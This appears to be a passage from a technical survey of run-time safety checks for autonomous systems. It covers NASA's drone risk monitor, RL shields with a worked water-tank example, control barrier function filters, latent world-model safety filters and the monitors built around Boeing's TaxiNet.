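| Hazard | Limit | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby obstacle | Less than 50 ft (15 m) away | Hover |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight time left | Land immediately |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Signal below a minimum | Fly to the assigned landing site |

For loss of control, the system calculates a graded risk once per second. It uses the wind and the condition of the autopilot and motors to estimate the probability of losing control. It also predicts where the drone would fall and how likely it would be to cause a casualty there. The casualty estimate depends on how many people are in the area, how many of them are indoors and how hard the drone would hit.

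Before the flights, the engineers divided the estimates of the probability of losing control and the likely harm into four classes each, and assigned a response to every combination. For example, if the probability is between 10 and 50 percent ("probable") and the likely harm is "minor", the drone diverts to the assigned landing site. If both estimates are low, it continues its flight.

A fixed wind limit would ground the drone over an empty field as well as over a crowd. With a graded risk estimate, the drone can cross the field but divert when it approaches the crowd in the same wind. However, graded estimates are harder to verify. Engineers can test the 50 ft rule by flying towards an obstacle, but the risk estimate depends on several models and on population data, and an error in any of them could cause a missed intervention. The graded system also still has sharp boundaries, so a rise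 in the probability of losing control from 9 to 11 percent can change the response although the danger has hardly changed.

NASA first flew the drone 61 times with the system disconnected from the autopilot and recorded what the system would have done. In another 54 flights, between July 2022 and October 2023, the system could command the autopilot. On one of these flights, it twice commanded the drone to hover near buildings, diverted it towards the landing site as it approached a crowd, and commanded it to land immediately when it was over a denser crowd. The pilot took over after each intervention and flew on to the next hazard. On another flight, the system responded to six hazards, including a low battery.

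The drone flew over an empty test range, and the buildings and crowds existed only in software. The researchers left the motors and autopilot intact to avoid losing the aircraft. They gave the system a constant wind value of 8 m/s, which kept the likelihood of loss of control at "probable" or higher, so only the population below the drone could change the graded response. The flights showed that the system issues the intended commands, but they did not test whether it detects when a drone is about to fail. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that testing with virtual hazards was not full validation.

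The immediate landing over the crowd is also open to question, because a controlled descent, though perhaps less dangerous than a crash, still brings the drone down among people. The system sent the drone to its assigned landing site when the risk was moderate, but ordered it to land on the spot when the risk was highest, even if there was clear ground nearby.

Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020) propose a live risk model for ships too, in *Towards Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Ships*. They use a hazard analysis to identify unsafe control actions, then turn the results into a Bayesian network, which links causes and consequences by probabilities. The ship's control system can then update the risk with live data and use it in its decisions. Such a network can combine more causes than NASA's four-by-four table, but it needs probabilities, and autonomous ships have little accident history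 from which to estimate them.

### When rules conflict

A system with many rules can reach a situation in which it can't obey them all. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when the car in front is too close and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, both can apply at once.

NASA's drone resolves conflicts between commands with a fixed ranking: immediate landing first, then the assigned landing site, then hovering. During the flight with four interventions, the drone came too close to a building just as it was approaching a crowd. The system ignored the command to hover and sent the drone towards the landing site. This is sensible if the crowd is the greater danger, but the ranking stays the same however close the building is.

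*Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Moreno, 2019) describes a general procedure from the Carnegie Mellon group behind the fenced drone. Each rule *i* has a set *μᵢ*(*s*) of permitted actions, and the check looks for an action in all of these sets. If there is none, it drops the rule with the lowest priority and tries again with the rest.

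The group tried this with two small drones that people flew with game controllers. One rule kept a drone inside a virtual fence, and the other kept the two drones apart by pushing one away when the other approached. When the pushed drone reached the fence, the rules conflicted, and it broke one of them whichever had priority. It stopped at the fence and the other drone came too close when the fence rule had priority, and it crossed the fence when the separation rule did.

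Engineers can find some conflicts before the system runs. SMOF generates a rule for each hazard separately, then combines the models and searches for situations in which two rules require incompatible interventions. It found none among the four rules for the runway robot. The model checker detects obvious contradictions, such as raising and lowering the same speed, but engineers have to list less obvious incompatibilities themselves. The tool that Woodman and colleagues were developing compared rules only in pairs, so it could miss a conflict that arises from three rules together.

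As a last resort, their Safety Protection System also stops the robot if two restrictions contradict each other during operation. Stopping is often a good fallback for a slow robot on a flat floor, but it can make some accidents worse. Masson cites research which found that in most accidents between people and robots, the robot crushes someone against an object. If the robot stops in that position, the person stays trapped.

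### Hazards that nobody listed

Even correct and consistent rules don't protect against hazards they don't describe. Woodman and colleagues found that none of the systematic methods they investigated would identify the hazards of a user whose clothes are wet from rain. Their checklist helped them find more hazards, but they built it by considering a factory floor, a restaurant and a home, and they expected it to need additions for other places.

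Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, identified a class of hazards that neither research nor safety standards covered at the time. They arise when an object that a robot is handling interacts dangerously with something nearby. For example, a robot might put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. The bowl and the stove are each harmless on their own, and the robot has not collided with anything. Listing every dangerous pair of objects would be impractical, so Ertle proposed general risk rules that would also apply to situations the designers had not foreseen. The robot would predict the results of its possible actions and use these rules to rate their risk. Ertle assumed the rules would be incomplete, and explored ways for robots to learn more of them from human demonstrations.

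Some simpler rules also cover causes that the analysts did not foresee, because they respond to effects. Two of the 22 rules for the sorting robot stop it when its weight changes unexpectedly or when it moves without a command, whether a child has climbed onto it, someone has pushed it or something else has happened. Similarly, the 5 cm rule covers any obstacle that the laser scanner can detect.

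Such rules still depend on the sensors. In 2016 a Knightscope security robot drove into a toddler at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley, causing a minor injury. Masson reports that the child had fallen to the ground and the robot could not detect him. Hitting a person was an obvious hazard, but a rule to stop for people would not have helped. The analysis would also have had to identify that the robot's sensors could miss a person lying on the ground. The following year, a robot of the same model fell down a flight of stairs into a fountain in Washington, D.C.

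Limiting a robot's scope leaves fewer hazards for analysts to overlook. Benjumea and colleagues recommend Safe-ROS for robots in bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards, such as nuclear facilities, where operators can control what enters the area. Homes change from day to day, and Woodman and colleagues consider it neither practical nor desirable to rearrange them to suit a robot.

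## Learning agents and spacecraft: computing the permitted actions in advance

Engineers wrote most of the service robots' rules by considering one hazard at a time. If they have a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings, they can instead compute which actions are safe in each state the model covers. The safety evaluation then produces the run-time check directly, as a table of permitted actions or a formula that a computer solves many times per second.

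Computer scientists use such tables, called shields, to protect software that learns by trial and error. Control engineers use the formulas to filter commands to drones and spacecraft. Both methods start by finding the safe set.

### A game against the environment

A reinforcement learning agent improves its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, by trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. It has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad, which is harmless in a video game but could wreck a real machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that engineers compute before the learning starts, and that blocks dangerous actions both while the agent learns and afterwards.

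The computation needs a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The model lists everything that could happen after each action, but it doesn't need probabilities. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks any outcome the model allows and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the system ever breaks the safety rule. The winning region, or safe set, contains all the states from which the controller can ensure that it never loses, whatever the environment does.

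To find this region, the algorithm starts with every state that satisfies the rule. It removes each state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no such states remain. During operation, the shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

### A water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank whose controller learns to save energy. For an example that is easier to work through by hand, suppose a smaller tank must always hold between 0 and 10 litres. In each step, an open valve adds 2 litres and people use 0 or 1 litre. To limit wear, the controller must keep the valve in its new position for three steps after every change.

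If the controller opens the valve when the tank holds 4 litres and nobody uses any water, the level rises to 6, 8 and then 10 litres, and the controller can close the valve just in time. If it opens the valve at 5 litres, the level could rise to 7, 9 and then 11 litres, overflowing the tank. At 9 litres the danger is obvious, but the controller isn't yet allowed to close the valve, so the shield has to block it from opening the valve when the level is above 4 litres.

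Closing the valve is dangerous when the tank is nearly empty. From 3 litres, the level could fall to 2, 1 and 0 before the controller can reopen the valve, which is only just acceptable. From 2 litres, the tank could run out before the third step ends, so the shield must block closing below 3 litres.

The algorithm reaches the same limits by elimination. A state consists of the level, the valve's position and the number of steps since the last change (one, two, or three or more). That gives 11 × 2 × 3 = 66 states that currently obey the rule. The first round removes the six states with either 9 or 10 litres and a valve that must stay open, or 0 litres and a valve that must stay closed. The second round removes three more states that could lead to one of these six. The third round removes none, leaving 57. Hobbs and colleagues would call the 66 states the constraint set and the 57 the viability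 kernel, the largest safe set that any controller could achieve.

Once the valve has been in one position for three steps, the shield permits these actions:

| Level | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 litres | Must open | Must stay open |
| 1–2 litres | May open or stay closed | Must stay open |
| 3–4 litres | May open or stay closed | May close or stay open |
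| 5–8 litres | Must stay closed | May close or stay open |
| 9–10 litres | Must stay closed | Must close |

The agent can learn to save energy wherever the table permits more than one action. For the 100-litre tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres and from closing it when the tank holds less than 4.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way interferes as little as possible, given its model. It can still intervene unnecessarily many times, because the model must cover the worst case. Opening the small tank's valve at 5 litres would be safe if people used just 1 litre over the next three steps, but the shield can't predict whether they will.

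### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Engineers can connect a shield to an agent in two ways. In the first, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, so the agent never tries any others. The learning program must be able to accept a different list at every step.

Alternatively, the agent picks freely and the shield replaces its choice if it is unsafe. This works even with a finished agent that nobody can modify, since the agent doesn't need to know about the shield. During training, though, the developers have to decide what the agent should learn from a correction. Suppose it proposes to open the valve at 7 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. The developers can penalise the proposal, which discourages the agent from repeating it but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. Or they can give the proposal the replacement's reward. The agent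 may then never stop proposing to open the valve at 7 litres, because it has always earned a good reward for doing so. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

They tested shields on four kinds of simulated task:

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Result with the shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots on two small grids | Hitting walls or a moving opponent, or (on one grid) staying too long on a bomb | No negative rewards, and usually faster learning |
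| Car driving around a block | Hitting a wall | No crashes, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without divers | No violations, and about the same score |
| 100-litre water tank | Overflowing, running dry or switching the valve too soon | The best policy, reached sooner than without a shield |

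The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less to compute. In one grid task, the robot found the best route only when it received no penalties for corrections and could submit a ranked list of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one.

The shields prevent violations by design, provided that their models and information are correct. These tests made that condition easy to meet, because the grid shields had exact models and the *Seaquest* shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. The results on learning speed are less certain. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) criticises publications in this field for tuning their own safe methods while leaving ordinary agents on default settings.

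### Limiting the probability of harm

The tank's shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm. For a drone in gusty wind, that could rule out most useful actions. Later shields therefore allow actions with a small probability of harm.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced an early version of the δ-shield and tested it on the game *Pac-Man*. A δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if it is too much riskier. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that these separate comparisons don't limit the total risk. In one example, an agent can take two optional risks of 10 percent each before it faces an unavoidable third one. Each optional risk less than doubles the probability of harm compared with the safest action, so a shield that tolerates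 a doubling allows both. The total probability of harm is then 27.1 percent (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10 percent if the agent takes neither optional risk. Software agents that can retry a blocked command raise a similar problem.

Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield with a probability limit can't always be both safe and as permissive as possible. Suppose that a coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B, each room offers a harmless action and one that destroys the robot, and the designers accept a 50 percent risk of destruction. A policy that takes the destructive action in only one room is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to destroy the robot. If the robot proposes the destructive action in room A, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in room B, so a veto might block an acceptable policy. If the shield allows the action in A,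 it has to veto it in B, which blocks the acceptable policy of taking it only in B.

The designers therefore have to decide which risks to permit. Heck and colleagues' shields begin by allowing only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's proposed choices. They permit each choice only if the worst policy they would then allow still meets the limit. The order of the log matters because a useless risk near the start can use up the allowance for a useful one later.

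The table compares three shields on agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of harm and then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | Shield that tolerates no risk | δ-shield | New shield built from a log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 0%, 2% allowed | 0%, 2% allowed | 10%, 20% allowed |
| Power management, 1% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, nearly all allowed | 1%, 79% allowed |
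| Drone delivery, 20% | 0%, 21% allowed | 24%, nearly all allowed | 20%, 66% allowed |

In these three tasks, the δ-shield behaved either like the strictest shield or like no shield at all. The new shield always stayed within the limit and used the whole allowance, though in power management this added very little freedom.

These calculations assume that the engineers know the probability of every outcome. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities from trials. If an action caused no harm in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but with 95 percent confidence the true risk could be as high as 3.6 percent. After 10,000 harmless trials, the upper limit falls to about 0.04 percent. Their shield calculates such a range for every outcome and assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges.

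In three simulated environments, shields built from the simplest estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce. The cautious shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward until more data were available. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required level. The researchers took up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a real machine. They measured safety over only 15 episodes per run, too few to confirm a low probability of harm, so the main evidence for these shields is the proof.

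### The smallest safe change

A valve is either open or closed, but a speed can take any value, so a check can change it slightly instead of vetoing it. Control engineers describe the safe set with a function *h* of the system's state, which is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. To keep the system inside, a filter enforces the barrier condition

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

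where *α* is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. Far from the boundary, the system may approach it quickly. The permitted speed of approach falls as the system gets closer, and on the boundary *h* may not decrease at all. If some available command satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, *h* is called a control barrier function.

Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, write the filter as an optimisation problem:

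minimise |*u* − *u*ₚ| over the available commands *u*, subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where *u*ₚ is the proposed command. If the proposed command already satisfies the condition, the answer is to leave it alone.

Suppose a robot is 4 m from a wall. Let *h* be the distance in metres, let the command *u* be the speed towards the wall, and let *α*(*h*) be 0.5*h*. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so d*h*/d*t* is −*u* and the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0.5*h*. At 4 m the limit is 2 m/s. If the planner proposes 3 m/s, the filter changes it to 2 m/s, the closest speed that satisfies the condition. If the planner keeps proposing 3 m/s, the filter slows the robot further as it approaches. The robot is about 1.5 m from the wall after two seconds and 0.5 m after four, and in the model it never reaches the wall.

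This smooth approach causes a false intervention. The delivery robot, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and brakes of 2 m/s², can stop from 3 m/s in 3.75 m, so the original command was still safe at 4 m. The designers could replace the constant 0.5 with 2, which raises the limit at 4 m to 8 m/s. But to keep to the limit as it falls, the robot would then have to brake at 16 m/s², eight times what its brakes can do. The simple model doesn't account for this because it treats changes in speed as instant. To find a limit that is both safe and permissive, the designers need an *h* that depends on speed as well as distance.

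### A spacecraft and two drones

A suitable *h* is harder to find for a drone, which moves sideways by tilting. While the drone hovers level, changing its thrust doesn't immediately push it sideways, and rotating it takes time to have an effect. Llanes and colleagues explain that the usual barrier conditions for the drone's position can then fail, because the command drops out of the formula and the filter has nothing to adjust.

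Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology avoid this by combining a small safe set with a backup controller. They prove in advance that the backup controller can keep the system inside the set forever. During operation, the filter predicts whether the backup controller could still return the system to that set without breaking a limit on the way. Auto GCAS predicts its pull-up for the same reason, but the Georgia Tech filters predict a range of possible paths to allow for disturbances such as wind.

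Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, tested one such filter on a laboratory platform that rotates like a spacecraft. The platform had to keep pointing within a set angle of a fixed direction, as a spacecraft might have to do with a camera or an antenna. A person steered it with a joystick and could give unsafe commands. At each update, the filter went through three steps:

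1. It predicted every state the platform could reach if it followed the person's command for a short time.
2. It predicted every state the platform could reach after that if the backup controller took over.
3. It passed on the command if all these states respected the pointing limit and the last ones lay inside the small safe set. Otherwise it applied the backup controller's torque.

The filter took about 1 millisecond to run, and the platform updated its controls about 10 times per second, so the filter used roughly a hundredth of the available time. It switches completely to the backup rather than computing the smallest safe change.

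Llanes and colleagues tested a filter that looks for the smallest change to a controller's commands, using two drones that each moved in a vertical plane. A deliberately unsafe controller sent both drones towards the same point. The filter predicted their possible states under a backup controller and adjusted the commands just enough to keep a safe return possible, so the drones stayed apart. With eight state variables across the two drones, a small onboard computer needed less than 5 milliseconds for the prediction and less than 1 millisecond for the optimisation, which allowed 100 updates per second. If the optimisation finds no solution, the filter uses the backup command.

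Hobbs and colleagues classify run-time assurance by how it intervenes and by how it identifies safe states. Simplex designs switch to a backup, while active set invariance filters adjust the command. Either kind can be explicit, with a safe set defined before use, or implicit, with a backup controller that the system simulates during use. Most of the checks described so far fit into this scheme:

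| | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches to a backup action | Water tank's shield, if it corrects actions | Auto GCAS, spacecraft platform |
| Makes the smallest safe change | Robot and wall | Two drones |

An explicit check needs little computing during operation, but someone has to work out the whole safe set beforehand. An implicit check avoids that work but, like Auto GCAS, tests only its own backup and no other escape.

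### When the model is wrong

Like SMOF's rules, shields and filters are only as reliable as the model they are computed from. If a worn valve adds 2.2 litres per step instead of 2, the shield would still permit opening it at 4 litres, which could bring the small tank to 10.6 litres.

Another weakness of the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues is that they permit every action once the environment does something the model rules out. The controller only has to succeed in environments that match the model, so their algorithm counts the game as won when the environment contradicts it. Designers should therefore treat such a contradiction as an alarm and have a separate fallback ready, such as shutting off the water supply.

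Engineers usually deal with model errors by making the model more pessimistic. If the valve might add up to 3 litres per step, the shield has to block opening it above 1 litre instead of above 4. The Georgia Tech filters similarly allow for any disturbance up to a fixed size. This protects the system from errors that engineers can bound, but causes more false interventions. A gust stronger than the bound, or a broken rotor, would still invalidate the guarantee.

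A model can also be accurate but leave out something that matters. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested each method in 108 runs in which a simulated car received faulty orders, for example to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Three checks designed to prevent collisions detected none of the faults. The car completed 40 to 48 percent of its missions with these checks and 44 percent without any check. Another check, which also predicted whether the car would reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and have enough fuel, detected 59 percent of the faults and raised the success rate to 73 percent. The car still entered restricted areas in 15 percent of the runs, about half as often as before.

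### More variables than a computer can list

Computing a safe set exactly, state by state, soon becomes impossible because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If engineers divide each variable into 100 values, the spacecraft platform's five variables give 10 billion combinations, and the two drones' eight variables give 10 million billion.

Engineers can instead use an implicit filter, or shrink the problem by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, the shield for the simulated car left out the car's exact position and included only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

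Neither approach helps much when the hazard is hard to describe with a few variables, such as a robot spilling a liquid that it observes only through a camera. For such hazards, researchers have begun to build filters on world models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the results of an action. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and the world model predicts how this list will change. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a latent state of 544 numbers. One network learns to recognise failures from these numbers. The filter then learns, from sequences of events predicted by the world model, how close each state is to an unavoidable failure and which actions lead away from it. An exact calculation with 544 numbers is infeasible, so the filter only approximates the safe set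 and lacks the guarantee that a shield or barrier function would give.

These filters can adapt to new hazards more easily than a hand-written rule can. *AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator change the hazard at run time by supplying an image of what the robot must avoid. This works because the filter was trained with many different images as possible hazards.

Their main weakness is the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how a world model can predict a harmless outcome in a situation unlike its training data. The filter then overestimates safety and can miss even kinds of failure that it has learned to recognise. The paper proposes making the filter account for the model's uncertainty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that planning can make such errors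 worse. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. If the filter uses the same model, it is likely to approve them, much as a robot's planner and check can both miss an obstacle when they share a laser scanner.

The encoder can also discard information that the filter needs. Suppose it doesn't record whether a cup is full. The filter must then treat full and empty cups alike, so it either prevents the robot from tilting an empty cup or lets it spill a full one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution this loss of information causes and compares three designs. Developers can train a failure detector on an unchanged world model, include examples of failures when they train the world model, or add a second encoder trained only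 on safety. The first design can't recover information the world model has discarded.

### Agents that rely on the check

An agent trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it, because an agent offered only safe actions never learns what is wrong with the others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that when the researchers suddenly switched off a shield, agents that had relied on it too heavily still had to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. The researchers propose phasing the shield out instead, applying it with a probability that falls as training continues and penalizing the agent for the unsafe actions that get through. This works in a simulator, or where the forbidden actions are undesirable but not dangerous, because the agent has to make mistakes to learn from them.

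Agents can depend on a run-time check for performance as well as safety. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents controlled simulated machines and chose how long to wait between commands. When the researchers disabled the run-time check and its penalty, the agent balancing a pole on a cart had to issue commands nearly twice as often, and a measure of the cart and pole's deviation rose from 2.95 to 5.81. For a simulated drone, the same measure tripled.

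An agent's dependence on an always-on shield does no harm until the shield fails or the system leaves the conditions that the model covers. Developers then need to know how the agent behaves alone, which they can't learn from the combined system's safety record. In one of Heck and colleagues' drone tasks, an agent that chose its actions at random had a 96 percent probability of harm without a shield. The strictest shield reduced this to zero while allowing 72 percent of the agent's choices, so anyone who looked only at accidents would have rated the random agent perfectly safe.

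The number of corrections is more informative, but it can also mislead. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) presents Aegis, a method that tunes the thresholds at which a shield takes over. Without tuning, the shield intervened 642 times, more than twice as often as with tuning, yet it allowed an average of 117 safety violations, considerably more than the tuned shield did. A high count can therefore result from a poor agent or a badly set shield. To tell which, developers can run the agent in simulation with the shield recording vetoes without enforcing them, then count how many of the vetoed actions lead to harm.

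## Aircraft that taxi by camera

Shields and barrier functions start from a model of the system, but nobody can write an exact model of what a camera will record on every runway in every light. Engineers therefore have to test a network that processes images to find its weak points. Several research groups have done this for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway.

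TaxiNet takes a picture from a camera on the aircraft's right wing and estimates two numbers: the distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. A simple controller then steers towards the line. In the version that Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested on a simulated Cessna moving at 5 m/s, the steering command is

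tan(−0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*),

where *p* is the estimated distance and *θ* the estimated angle. The controller has no other information about position, so it acts on a wrong estimate exactly as it would on a right one.

### When TaxiNet errs

Boeing gave researchers 11,108 representative images, for which Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, report average errors of 1.185 m and 7.86°. The taxiway extends 8 m to either side of the line. The researchers also sorted positions into five categories, from far left to far right, and headings into three. TaxiNet put 62 percent of the images in the right position category and 70 percent in the right heading category, but its accuracy varied greatly:

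| Actual state of the aircraft | Estimated correctly | Estimated as centred or straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the centreline | 84% | – |
| Far left | 25% | 38% |
| Far right | 36% | 24% |
| Heading straight | 67% | – |
| Heading left | 96% | 4% |
| Heading right | 52% | 38% |

TaxiNet almost never confused one side of the centreline with the other. Its more dangerous error was to classify an aircraft near the edge as on the centreline, because the controller then makes no correction. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy on the centreline to training images taken mostly from there, and suspect that accuracy differs between left and right because the camera is mounted on one wing.

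The network's performance also depends on light. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes simulated taxi runs at different hours with a version of the network trained on pictures from 9 a.m. It performed satisfactorily only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier pictures were too dark, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway in front of the camera.

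Chakraborty and colleagues tested a different version, which the evening shadow hardly affected. Clouds also made little difference, because the software averages and shrinks each picture before the network processes it. Runway markings caused more trouble. In the morning, the network treated a stripe at the side of one runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. From the same starting point at night, the stripe was too dark to cause this error and the aircraft stayed on the runway. Elsewhere on that runway, darkness hid the real centreline and caused a failure that did not occur by day.

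A rule against taxiing in the afternoon would therefore protect the version that He and colleagues tested but restrict the other version for little benefit.

### Monitors around the network

Formal safety assurances had fallen behind autonomous technology, largely because machine learning is hard to predict, so DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up its Assured Autonomy programme (*Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*, DARPA, 2020). Under this programme, Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to add a run-time check to Boeing's taxiing system.

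*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why Cofer's team at Collins did not try to certify the neural network itself. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, developers must show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else, normally by tracing the code back to the requirements. That doesn't work for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that don't correspond to particular requirements.

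The team used a version of the Simplex architecture. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using TaxiNet:

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity | By default |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the line by detecting edges and patterns in camera images | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
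| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another program orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, based on the aircraft's present position and where it would stop if it braked now.

Suppose the runway edge is 10 m from the centreline. An aircraft is 6 m from the line, points 10° towards the edge and can brake at 1 m/s². At 5 m/s it needs 12.5 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways while braking. If the position estimate could be wrong by 2 m, the aircraft might stop 10.2 m from the line, past the edge, so the check has to intervene. At 2.5 m/s, an aircraft in the same place would drift only 0.5 m and stop at most 8.5 m from the line. Slowing down early leaves time for TaxiNet's estimates to improve or for the monitor's uncertainty to shrink, and may avoid a halt. The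 team wanted to minimise unnecessary halts because a stationary aircraft blocks the runway.

To test the check, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and used to taxi at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and used to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the demonstrations. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, false interventions or missed interventions, so these results show that the check can handle a grossly defective network but not how reliably it would catch rarer or smaller errors. The team used formal specifications to generate the selector and the program that issues the orders, along with proofs that both are correct. The proofs cover the decisions but not the accuracy of the position estimates used to make them.

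### From error rates to the chance of leaving the taxiway

To calculate how likely the whole system is to fail, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities based on the measured errors. If the aircraft is heading right, for example, the table gives a probability of 0.516 that the network outputs "right", 0.377 that it outputs "straight" and 0.107 that it outputs "left". The controller steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead in response, the aircraft moves, and the process repeats. A model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

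From the centreline, a straight-heading aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. To leave on the right, it has to turn right by mistake and then fail to turn back twice. The published model gives these errors probabilities of 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172, so the chance of all three is

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.0091, or 0.91 percent.

Leaving on the left adds less than 0.01 percentage points, because TaxiNet rarely misjudges a left heading.

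The researchers then added a guard that rejects doubtful readings. Using 5,554 other images, they looked for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5°. When a new image produces one of these patterns, the guard discards the reading and the system takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts or enters a fail-safe state.

The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9 percent. The last two rows of the table follow from the published model's probabilities for the first three moves.

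| | Without the guard | With the guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Correct position category | 62% | 66% |
| Correct heading category | 70% | 76% |
| Chance of leaving the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Chance of turning too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard more than halves both risks, even though it improves individual readings only modestly. An aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several errors in a row, so small reductions in each error compound into a larger reduction in risk.

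The guard still misses most errors. TaxiNet put 3,333 images in the wrong heading category, and the guard rejected 1,143 of them, about a third. It also rejected 840 images whose heading category was correct. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because TaxiNet could have estimated the position wrongly or made a large error within the right category. A rejection also does little harm if the next image is better.

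That last condition is a weak point of the calculation. The model treats successive readings as independent, which makes ten rejections in a row extremely unlikely (0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million). Real pictures taken moments apart are nearly identical, so if a shadow triggers the guard once, it will probably do so again. Similarly, if the guard misses an error caused by a misleading stripe, the same error can recur in every picture until the aircraft has passed the stripe. The true risk could therefore be much higher than 0.4 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes representative images and conditions that do not change.

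In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024) start from the requirement that the aircraft stay safe, derive the conditions that the network's outputs must satisfy, and check the outputs against those conditions at run time.

### A detector trained on failures

Chakraborty and colleagues found starting positions from which TaxiNet's readings had large errors but the controller recovered, and others from which small errors took the aircraft off the runway. They therefore classified images by what happened to the aircraft afterwards.

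Researchers sampled about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover in a flight simulator, and recorded how TaxiNet would steer in each. They then worked backwards from the runway's edges to find every state from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds. Unlike a shield's safe set, this set of states depends on how TaxiNet steers. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days for simulating a million taxi runs.

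The researchers used the results to label 240,000 images from three airports in the morning and at night. They trained a second neural network on these images to recognise those that lead to failure, then tested it on evening images from the same airports and two new airports.

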